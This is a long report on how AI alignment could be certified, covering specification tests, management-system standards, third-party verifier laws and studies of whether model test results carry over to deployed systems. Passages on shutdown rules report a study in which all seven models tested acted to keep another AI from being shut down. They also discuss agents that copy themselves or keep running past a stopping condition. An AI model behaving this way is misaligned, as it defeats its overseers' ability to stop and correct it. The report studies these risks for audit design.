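*SpecEval* (2025) turned specifications into tests. The researchers broke each specification into separate statements about behaviour. One language model wrote prompts to test each statement, the models being tested replied, and another model judged whether each reply followed the statement. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers against three specifications and found gaps in compliance between developers of up to 20 per cent.

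The researchers also asked for what they call three-way consistency, in which a developer's model follows the developer's specification as judged by the developer's own model. This is a weak test, since a judge that misreads a rule may approve of a model that misreads it in the same way. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass, and the developer can't easily blame it on a hostile examiner when the judge is its own model.

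Two details of the method matter if such scores are to support a certificate. The researchers used GPT-4.1 in every role when generating the test prompts, so the prompts may suit some models better than others. They also had each model choose its most probable next word every time. Commercial products usually allow some variation, so the clinic's patients might get replies that never came up in the test.

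For the flagship models, *SpecEval* averaged the scores of three judges, and an average can hide disagreement. Suppose three judges each read the same 100 replies and each fails 20 of them. The average compliance rate is 80 per cent whether they all fail the same 20 or each fails a different 20. In the first case, they agree completely and the developer knows what to fix. In the second, they disagree on 60 replies, each failed by only one judge, so they are interpreting the rules differently.

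*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined both the models and the specifications they are meant to follow. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and collected replies from twelve leading models. A similar case would be a customer asking the bank's agent for the truth about a loan that the bank has told the agent to promote. Scenarios in which the models disagreed strongly had 5 to 13 times as many violations of the specification as the others.

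Such disagreement is useful to an auditor because it shows where the rules are weak. The researchers found principles that contradict each other, passages that readers can interpret in several ways, and rules too coarse to separate a good reply from a poor one. When principles contradict each other, the model breaks one whatever it does, and more training won't help. But the violations don't show how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose hard scenarios.

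The language models that judged compliance in this study agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Raw agreement can be high largely by chance. Suppose two assessors each pass 90 of 100 replies and agree on 86 of them. If each had passed 90 per cent at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

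Both studies tested models that are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026. Contradictory and ambiguous rules are a problem for newer models too, and even a better model can't follow two incompatible rules.

### When the audited company writes the rules

Certifiers routinely assess companies against requirements the companies wrote themselves. A vendor writes the security target for a Common Criteria evaluation, and the maker of a thermometer states its intended purpose. An AI developer's specification can likewise serve as the stated requirement that certification needs, and anyone can read it before the audit starts.

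It also fits one account of alignment that Jha and colleagues describe, in which a model's behaviour should match its developer's intentions. No outsider is better placed than OpenAI to state its intentions. If the model departs from the Spec, a customer who chose it because of the Spec has been misled, and an independent finding that it departs would be valuable.

The first objection is that the company decides what its rules leave out. A developer that expects an audit has an incentive to write rules its models already follow, or rules so vague that hardly any reply could break them. It can also change the rules. KIberblick reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style in October. OpenAI had good reason to do so, since it wants style to follow users' preferences, but a model that broke one of those rules in September could comply in November without having changed.

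The users and the people affected had no say in the rules either. Even perfect conformity to a document that ranks the bank above its customer would show only that the model follows that ranking. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is evidence of direct alignment but little evidence of social alignment. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors define their own metrics and criteria rather than only check the company's choices, which helps when the rules are vague. But this would not give auditors special authority to decide what a sales agent owes a customer.

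Conformity to a specification seems certifiable if the certificate names the version of the document, as a Common Criteria certificate names the version of the product, and reports the result for each rule separately. By the arithmetic behind the clinic's certificate, a rule that the model breaks 1 time in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no violation in 300 replies. If an auditor tested 100 such rules, about five would pass, so a long list of clean results may well include a rule that the model breaks too often. The claim that a model "follows the Model Spec" would therefore be much stronger than the result for any single rule.

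Hennis advises companies to treat Microsoft's code as evidence rather than as a control, because a published promise doesn't constrain what a model does. The clinic could use a specification the same way, by picking the rules that matter to its patients, asking the vendor for test results on those rules, and then running its own tests on the assistant.

### A common minimum for every setting

Perhaps a certifier could avoid the dispute over whose rules count by certifying only the rules that everybody accepts. The three documents overlap a good deal, and all of them forbid a model to obstruct its own shutdown. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from 2025, contained red-line principles, such as never facilitating acts of extreme violence, that applied "across all deployments of our models". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a small set of hard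 rules that neither business customers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can.

A common minimum has advantages. The clinic and the bank want different things from the same language model, but neither wants one that copies itself to another computer when somebody turns it off. An auditor could test for this behavior once for both, and small companies could rely on a result they couldn't afford to produce themselves. A developer would also find it hard to weaken the criterion if several competitors had published the same one.

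Much of Microsoft's draft on human control is specific enough to test. According to Hennis, a model working on its own must have an agreed stopping condition and may not continue or restart afterwards without new authorisation. It must also not hide its actions from human auditors. A tester can give an agent a task that it could finish faster by ignoring the stopping condition, then check the logs to see whether it stopped. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) explains that the draft treats any violation as a failure, even if the model completes its task. A vendor therefore cannot excuse a violation by pointing to the completed task.

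Yet a rule can apply in every setting without having been tested in all of them. A chatbot that answers one message at a time has almost no opportunity to resist shutdown, so it easily passes a test for such resistance. An agent that manages a company's servers may have the means to keep itself running. A certifier learns very little about the agent from testing the chatbot, even if both contain the same model. Testers can also try only a finite number of settings, a problem that Agarwal's theorem makes precise.

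The wording of a rule against resisting shutdown also leaves gaps. Someone has to decide whether it covers the shutdown of another model, and who may order a shutdown. In a 2026 working paper reported by Fortune (2026), seven models were given a task that would shut down another AI model, and all seven took steps to preserve it. As for who may give the order, presumably the clinic's manager may, but a patient who types "switch yourself off" may not. A certificate would have to name the people with this authority, who differ in every deployment.

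Honesty depends on interpretation far more than shutdown does. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not deceive its users. Anthropic's constitution lets an operator give the model a persona with another name, but the model may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Assessors could still disagree about whether the bank's agent deceives the customer by calling a card "our best offer" when it is the bank's only offer, or by not mentioning the advance on his wages. The bank and the consumer group disagreed in the same way about the sales conversations.

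OpenAI's recent changes may well make its models better, but they also make them harder to audit. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI also asks its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of the more authoritative instructions. Doctors who keep to the spirit of the rules are usually better doctors, but an auditor has to form an opinion about whether they have done so, whereas compliance with the letter can be checked against a list.

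Worked examples can narrow the room for opinion, as decided cases do in law, but only if the examples are hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An assessor learns nothing about "our best offer" from an example in which a customer asks for help with a bomb.

An auditor could instead give each rule to several independent assessors, measure how well they agree, and certify only the rules with high agreement. This would be honest, but it would probably keep the rule about stopping conditions and lose much of the rule about deception. To keep the deception rule, the auditor could narrow it to count only misstated fees, as in the bank's hypothetical certificate. Assessors could apply that rule consistently, but a sales agent would pass if it quoted every fee correctly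 and never mentioned that the interest rate triples after three months.

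## Management-system and ethics certificates: what organisations can buy today

A vendor that wants to reassure the clinic about its assistant can already buy several certificates. The best-known one, for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how the vendor runs its business. Other services examine the product, but by different criteria. A buyer who sees only a logo on a website could easily confuse these certificates.

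### A certificate for the organisation

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The vendor sets its own objectives, assesses the risks, picks controls for them, checks whether the controls work and fixes what doesn't. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and reporting concerns, and the vendor may leave some out if it can justify doing so.

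A scope statement defines which part of the organisation the certificate covers. One sample in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* covers the management system "governing ABC Corp’s role as an AI Service/Product Provider". If the clinic's vendor limited its scope to the team that makes its appointment software, the certificate would give the clinic no information about the team that makes the assistant. According to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, the certifier's auditors review the proposed scope and also look at dependencies outside it. These would often include the language model that the vendor rents from another company.

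The first audit has two stages. According to NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, auditors first review the documents, the scope, management's commitment and the initial design of the controls. They then check whether the system works in practice and conforms to the standard. This second stage typically takes one to three weeks, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return in the second and third years for shorter surveillance audits, each covering only a sample of the controls. Renewal requires another full audit.

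A surveillance audit can easily miss a problem because it checks only a sample of the controls. Suppose one of the 38 controls has lapsed and the auditor picks 10 at random. The chance of missing the lapsed one is 28 in 38, or about 74 per cent. A good auditor would do better by concentrating on the riskiest controls.

A companion standard governs the certifiers. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it covers how they calculate audit time, choose their teams and suspend or withdraw certificates, and it includes a certificate template. This should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable, at least in the amount of work behind them.

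The clinic can't learn from any of this how often the assistant misses an emergency. Suppose the vendor decides that missing 10 in 100 warning signs is acceptable. Its managers approve the target, its engineers measure a rate of 8 in 100, and they record the result. The vendor could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 with an assistant that would fail the clinic's criterion of fewer than 1 in 100.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of a working group that included academics, auditors and companies, identifies this gap in early drafts of such standards. Some drafts deliberately left the core meaning of "responsible" AI unspecified, while others specified it in detail but not necessarily in line with what governments or society wanted. The group thought that standards bodies should not decide whether the aim is safety, efficiency or profit, and that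 governments should take the lead. It warned that without agreed aims, purchasers could not compare one certification with another.

### Certificates and tests for a particular system

IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs a programme that starts from the AI system instead. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* lists four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor first works out what the system does, where people will use it and what ethical risks it creates for them. This profile determines which criteria apply and how demanding they are. The assessor then gathers evidence on whether the system meets those criteria, and a separate certifier reviews the case.

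The criteria on bias would probably matter most for the bank's credit software, while privacy would matter a great deal for the clinic's assistant, which reads messages about people's health. Alignment depends on the setting, so choosing criteria for each product suits it much better than using a single list. But two systems can then carry the same mark after meeting different requirements, so the buyer needs to see the criteria as well as the mark.

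None of the four areas covers how well a system does its job. An assistant could be open about its workings, treat every group equally, keep all its data private and still miss a tenth of heart attacks. IEEE nevertheless advertises its programme as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI", a much broader description than the four areas support.

BSI, the British Standards Institution, comes closer to testing the assistant's actual work. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that it had launched three AI assurance schemes. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes the scheme for language models that a customer has adapted and put to use. BSI tests the model's outputs in "realistic use cases" against measurable criteria, to help the customer show that the model is fit for its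 purpose. It mentions accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability.

This suits the clinic, because BSI would test the assistant with the clinic's instructions in place. But BSI doesn't publish the metrics or pass marks, or explain who picks the use cases. If the bank picks them, it might think it realistic to test the assistant on customers who want to compare two cards, and leave out customers who will run out of money before Friday.

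The service may not produce a certificate either. BSI labels the language-model scheme "Assessment" in its list of services, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but labels its general service for testing AI performance "Get Certified". According to BSI's *AI Performance Assessment*, that older service examines models and datasets for accuracy, robustness and bias between populations.

One of the other two October schemes assesses how the maker of an AI product identifies and manages the product's risks. The other checks high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition, against the EU AI Act. In March 2026 BSI announced that it had obtained temporary accreditation in the Netherlands for this work.

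| | Object | Criterion | Setting | People considered | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | The standard's requirements for policies, risk assessment and controls | Activities and role named in the scope statement | Those whom the organisation identifies as interested or affected | Three years, with yearly surveillance |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A particular AI system | Criteria on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, chosen for the system's risks | The use described in the risk profile | Those exposed to the risks that the assessor identifies | Unclear |
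| BSI, language models | A language model that the customer has adapted | Measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose | Realistic use cases | Not specified | No period stated |
| BSI, risk management | The way a maker manages an AI product's risks | Recognised risk frameworks | The product under assessment | Not specified | No period stated |
| BSI, biometrics | A high-risk biometric system | The EU AI Act's requirements | The provider's intended purpose | Anyone whose health, safety or rights the system puts at risk | At most four years under the Act |

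The blanks in the column on people are the most worrying for the clinic's patients, because a test with an excellent sample and an exact pass mark can still count only the errors that the paying customer cares about.

ISO and IEC are drafting guidance on how to build conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, rather than for organisations, which may lead to more consistent schemes. Germany's standards body, DIN, took comments on the draft until 3 November (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). The guidance is for scheme designers, so it would not itself give the clinic a product to buy.

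### The case for certifying the process

Organisations are still worth certifying because people who disagree about what an AI system should do can often agree on how its owner should make and review decisions about it. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires an organisation to identify interested parties and to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. Its controls include ways for people to report concerns. A stricter standard could also require organisations to record each important trade-off and who made it, and to answer complaints by a deadline.

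Suppose the bank had to meet such a standard. An auditor asks how it decided what the sales agent may offer to customers who are short of money. The record shows that the sales director approved credit cards in March, that a consumer group objected, and that 60 customers have complained since. Auditors may disagree about whether the decision was reasonable or shameful, but they can agree that the bank consulted the group, recorded its reasons and answered 52 of the complaints on time. They can therefore certify how the bank handled the decision even if the bank and the consumer group still disagree about it.

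Certifying the process also works better when the system changes. A test of release 4.2 of the clinic's assistant is weak evidence about release 4.3. If the vendor requires its staff to repeat the test before each release, and an auditor finds that they do, the clinic has some reason to trust release 4.3 too. This comes close to the continual governance that LaCroix wants.

But the bank could consult the consumer group every year, overrule it every year, and still have faultless records. The group might not see those records, because a management-system audit is mainly for the company and its customers. Requiring an organisation to consult people sometimes changes what it does, but it doesn't guarantee that the product is any better for them.

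### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly a product can depart from a certified process. PIP made silicone breast implants, which needed approval by a notified body before sale in the EU. It chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents. The design specified an approved silicone gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone, which French inspectors discovered in 2010. By then surgeons had fitted PIP implants in hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

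TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It did not look at PIP's business records or have any implants tested. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved gel from the inspectors. Invoices for the industrial silicone or a laboratory test of a few finished implants could have exposed the fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the company would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body, and the EU court answered in February 2017 in *Schmitt* (C-219/15).

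The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the maker's business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not meet the legal requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the notified body was involved to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim damages from that body. The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim. French courts have been more willing to find TÜV Rheinland negligent in other women's cases.

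Process audits are still useful despite the PIP case. PIP lied to its auditors, but most companies that make poor products do so through carelessness or bad judgment, which an auditor has a fair chance of noticing. The case does show that auditors have to check the product against the documents, as well as the documents against a standard. In response, EU device law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples.

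An AI auditor could do this far more easily. Testing an implant means cutting it open, but anyone with access to the clinic's assistant can send it 300 messages in an afternoon. The auditor could send them through an ordinary patient account, without telling the vendor which one, and compare the results with those in the vendor's files. *Schmitt* doesn't require this of someone who certifies an AI management system, because the judgment interpreted the old law on medical devices. A voluntary certificate also lacks the legal role that let Schmitt argue that TÜV Rheinland owed a duty to patients. The clinic would therefore do better to require unannounced tests in its contract.

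### Britain's plan for better auditors

A certificate also depends on competent auditors, and BSI has warned that qualified AI auditors are scarce. According to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*, BSI also said that many of the hundreds of British firms offering AI assurance develop AI themselves, which puts their independence in doubt. The worry is reasonable, although BSI sells accredited certification and benefits if buyers distrust its unaccredited rivals.

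The British government responded in September 2025 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The department counted more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It hoped this would grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to wider use of AI came down. Independent assurance firms made up only a small part of the market.

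On quality, the government planned to bring interested organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an AI auditor needs, as groundwork for a later scheme to certify or register individual auditors. On access, the same group would work out what information auditors need from the companies they assess, since companies are often reluctant to show outsiders their models and data. The government did not propose to give auditors a legal right of access, so a vendor that refused to show its test logs would mostly risk losing the audit. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

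The roadmap's current status is uncertain. The government's website now labels it as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. That label is routine after a change of government and doesn't show whether the new government will keep or drop the plans.

### Private verifiers chosen by the state

American lawmakers have been working on a more ambitious arrangement, in which a government approves private bodies to verify AI systems. The idea appeals to people who think officials lack the expertise to test AI and companies shouldn't test themselves. In the most attractive version, the government decides what outcomes it wants and the verifiers compete to find good ways to check for them. California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, changed a good deal before it became law.

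CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill's 2025 version, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time. Each body would have submitted its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, subject to the attorney general's minimum requirements. Developers would have had a strong reason to take part, because if a certified system injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The certifier's choice of criteria would therefore have been very important to injured people, who would have had no part in it.

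By June 2026 the bill no longer contained the shield, and it gave a state commission the task of setting standards. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists the commission's seven members, including two representatives of AI businesses, an academic, and one representative each of civil society and workers. The test under the commission's advanced standard would have been whether a system's risk was appropriate given its intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the people affected. Omidyar Network, a supporter, said the state would set public-interest outcomes and independent experts would verify them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI.

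The final law, signed on 9 September 2026, has no commission. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must state publicly that it doesn't endorse any AI system. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

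California will choose who may call themselves verifiers but won't set the outcomes they check. A small commission therefore doesn't have to decide what good behaviour means for every chatbot in the state. But one verifier could treat false reassurance as the main danger of a medical assistant and another could treat needless handovers as the main danger, and the clinic's vendor could hire whichever suits its product. Rival kosher agencies also choose their own standards, and this works because their customers care about the rules. It is too early to tell whether buyers of AI will care too.

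The law gives some protection against verifiers favouring their clients. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the company may not control the verifier's conclusions. Verifiers can also depend on companies to cover their computing costs. When the evaluator METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR had few good alternatives if it wanted to do the work, and the law's rule on fees does not clearly cover such gifts.

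A second law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell the audits it covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the company for a year afterwards, which would have been a better safeguard, since an auditor can be lenient in the hope of a job offer after the audit. Under SB 813's definition, the audits cover the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so they too mostly examine the organisation.

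Other American proposals would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July that the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which would require these developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and that the governor had signalled he would sign it. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law, including whether it had followed its own safety framework. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a national centre license verifiers. These verifiers would also judge whether the developer's framework was adequate, so they would have considerably more influence over the outcome than the Illinois auditors.

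Both measures mainly address the dangers of the most advanced models, where people largely agree on what to prevent. A verifier could not use either one to decide what the bank's agent should offer a customer before payday.

### How people read the marks

There is little research on what people take an AI certificate to mean. The best direct evidence is *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels raised people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, and the effect was stronger for serious decisions. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data, but that worries about the system's performance were harder to address.

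This result is good for companies that sell labels, but a label can also raise patients' trust in the clinic's assistant when the certifier never tested it on messages like theirs. The study doesn't show how many people would read a certificate's scope or notice that it covered the vendor's management.

The marketing makes this mistake more likely. BSI (2025) tells potential clients that ISO/IEC 42001 certification signals that an organisation "adheres to the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". A customer who believed this would think the auditors had compared the company's conduct with that of the most ethical companies, when they had only checked its management system against the standard's requirements.

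Even a specialist news site can blur the distinctions. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports on BSI's tests of a face-recognition product, which covered bias and poor-quality data, among other things, and confirmed the company's claims about performance. The headline calls the result a "trust mark", and the article refers to the company's "ISO 42001 accreditation", although the company holds a certificate. Police forces that might buy such products can ask for the full results, but the people whose faces the cameras scan would have to rely on whatever the police or the company chose to publish.

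## Whether test results carry over to a particular use

A vendor selling the clinic an assistant can usually show test results for the language model inside it. The model's developer has published scores for truthfulness, bias and refusals, which the vendor can quote for free. The evidence behind the clinic's hypothetical certificate cost far more, because two physicians had to read 1,300 messages from the clinic's patients. Certification would be much cheaper if a model's results held for every product built on it, or if one clinic's results held for the next.

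### Model, scaffolding and context

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at the University of Oxford argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) that a model's scores cannot by themselves support a claim about a system in use. They write the system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model. S is the scaffolding, the software around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools and user interface. C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what task and under whose oversight. S and C together make up the setting. At the clinic, S includes the automatic handover and C includes the nurse who answers within ten minutes.

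The paper gives the example of two clinical decision support systems that use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies first. If a user asks whether two drugs interact, the first system answers at once and the second waits for this information. Testing only the model would give the same result for both systems, even though they behave differently.

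The formula is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify how much S and C affect behaviour. If their effect were small, a model's score would still be a good guide. The formula also describes behaviour rather than alignment, so somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as aligned.

### What sixteen benchmarks measure

Vishwarupe and colleagues began by checking what common benchmarks measure. They audited ten influential ones and one that tests automated judges, then added five more to see whether the pattern held. Two trained coders from outside the team rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions: clarifying vague requests, letting the user steer the process, helping the user check the answer, remembering earlier turns, building shared understanding, repairing misunderstandings, adapting to the particular user, and placing the task in a realistic workflow. The coders agreed on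 120 of the 128 ratings (kappa = 0.87).

None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a model helps the user check its answer. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's rules, received even partial credit for letting the user steer. Even WildBench, which draws on more than a million real chats, marks only a single reply against a checklist. A model could do very well on such a test without ever asking a patient with a tight chest whether the pain has spread to her arm.

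The zeros depend partly on a strict definition. One coder would have given HELM, a broad suite of tests, partial credit for its measures of explanation, but the team settled on the lower rating. The eight dimensions come largely from research on how people work with computers, and other researchers would have chosen different ones. The audit also covers only what benchmarks measure, not whether their scores predict behaviour in use. A score can predict something it doesn't measure, as scores on a written driving test may well predict crashes.

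### The same instructions given to three models

The Oxford team then tested three models under four sets of standing instructions: a plain chatbot prompt, one that told the model to clarify the request first, one that told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one that told it to help the user check the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under each set, producing 180 transcripts. Of every 15 prompts, 12 left out something important and three were complete. Two coders rated the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had been given.

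The table gives the average score, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer on the incomplete prompts.

| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score to the top of the scale and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, although the differences between its scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The models also differed in how much they let the user steer. When told to propose a plan, Claude scored 1.50 and GPT-4o 0.42, while Llama scored zero in all 60 of its transcripts. A vendor that refined its instructions on one model could therefore lose the benefit by switching to another.

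The test is small, and each figure in the table is based on 12 replies. The researchers varied only the written instructions, not memory, tools or the user interface, and no real users took part. They held the context roughly constant, so the experiment supports the claim that M and S interact but provides no evidence about C. GPT-4o is also an old model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues add that evidence from a lower level, such as a model's replies to fixed prompts, gives an upper limit on how well a deployed system will do, but their own table contradicts this. Claude scored 0.42 with the plain prompt and 2.00 with better instructions, so a product can do better or worse than its bare model.

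A much larger experiment suggests that scaffolding often matters less. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffolding. One let the model use simple tools in a loop, and another had it criticise its own answer in a second pass. These two lowered the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had fixed in advance as making no practical difference. The third split each question into parts and merged the answers, and it lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

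Much of that loss may have occurred because the splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the model worked on open questions and then had to pick an option at the end. Changing the question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks, though Gringras scored the two formats by different methods. If the clinic's vendor added a step that split long messages, the word "chest" could end up in one part and "tight since lunch" in another.

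The effects also varied widely around their small averages. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, splitting the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffolds were simple, and Gringras built the experiment largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Even so, a certifier who knew only the averages could not have predicted either result. Gringras recommends testing each configuration, which for the clinic means testing the finished assistant.

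### The same answer for different people

Even a test of the finished assistant can mislead if whoever judges its answers knows nothing about the users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anyone might ask, six on each of eight themes. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice wrote profiles of invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model then rated the same answers for safety from 1 to 7, once without a user profile and once with each profile.

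| Health advice from | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model suggested weighing in once or twice a week, taking waist measurements and eating a little less. This advice is sensible for most people, but one of the invented users was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and such tracking could trigger a relapse. The model mentioned a history of disordered eating only at the end of its answer.

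In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users would get safer answers if they said more about themselves, by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. With five facts, the gap between the two ratings of Claude's health advice to highly vulnerable users shrank from 2.22 points to 1.44. For GPT-5's financial advice, it shrank from 1.86 to 0.75. People said they would disclose nearly the same facts that professionals considered most relevant, so knowing better which facts to disclose would probably not have closed the rest of the gap.

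Nobody compared the judge's ratings with those of human experts, and some of the ratings look debatable. One invented user had an inheritance, no savings and $3,500 of high-interest credit card debt. The paper faults the model for suggesting that he put the money in a savings account while he decides what to do with it. But the model also told him to pay off any debt with an interest rate above about 7 or 8 per cent, and a financial adviser might have rated its advice less harshly.

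*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already tested 18 models against user-specific safety standards and found that they did not meet them. Both studies used artificial cases. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used real ones in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. For 5,657 of these, earlier conversations revealed something lasting about the user, such as a chronic illness. A language model rated these 5,657 conversations twice on a scale adapted from Kempermann and colleagues, first without that information and then with it.

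About one in four conversations that had looked acceptable became high-risk once the judge had the user's profile, while only 6 to 10 per cent of the high-risk ones became acceptable. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. The judge rated 28 to 38 per cent of these conversations high-risk without the profiles and 55 to 68 per cent with them, depending on the country. Heavy lifting is good advice for many people but not for someone who has just had surgery. Some of ChatGPT's advice endangered people who had never used it. In one case it discouraged a parent from having a baby screened for tuberculosis after exposure.

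These figures are a language model's risk ratings, not counts of injuries. The participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations with a usable history were already riskier than average. The study also doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, since both used an AI judge with much the same instructions. An AI judge given details of someone's illness may rate almost any advice as worse. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but those conversations had been rated without the profiles.

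The clinic could improve on both studies by letting the physicians who classify the test messages consult medical records, with suitable safeguards for privacy, even though its assistant has no access to them. The physicians would then notice when a reply that suits most adults is wrong for the patient who received it. Access to records matters more for explanations of medicines than for the handover of emergencies, because the right answer about a medicine often depends on the patient's kidney function or other prescriptions.

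### What Agarwal's theorems rule out

A proof that covered every possible message would make sampling unnecessary. Agarwal's impossibility results, introduced earlier, concern such proofs. The May 2026 version of the paper develops these results in two parts.

A certifier who never passes a misaligned system and never rejects an aligned one must determine whether the output meets the requirement for every input. Earlier researchers had proved that this problem is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even when the requirement is simple and the inputs lie within fixed limits. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case in a reasonable amount of computing time. The difficulty grows quickly because the network can divide its inputs into an enormous number of regions and follow a different formula in each. For systems that can run any computer program, no method can solve every case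 even with unlimited time, but Agarwal notes that this stronger result doesn't apply to language models in use because their memory is limited.

The other part is about evidence, and the toy system with a threshold between 0 and 1 shows the steps:

1. The certifier asks *n* questions, each of them a number between 0 and 1.
2. These numbers leave at least one gap that is 1/(*n* + 1) wide or wider.
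3. Suppose the line between aligned and misaligned systems runs through the middle of that gap. Two systems with thresholds on either side of the line then give identical answers to all *n* questions.
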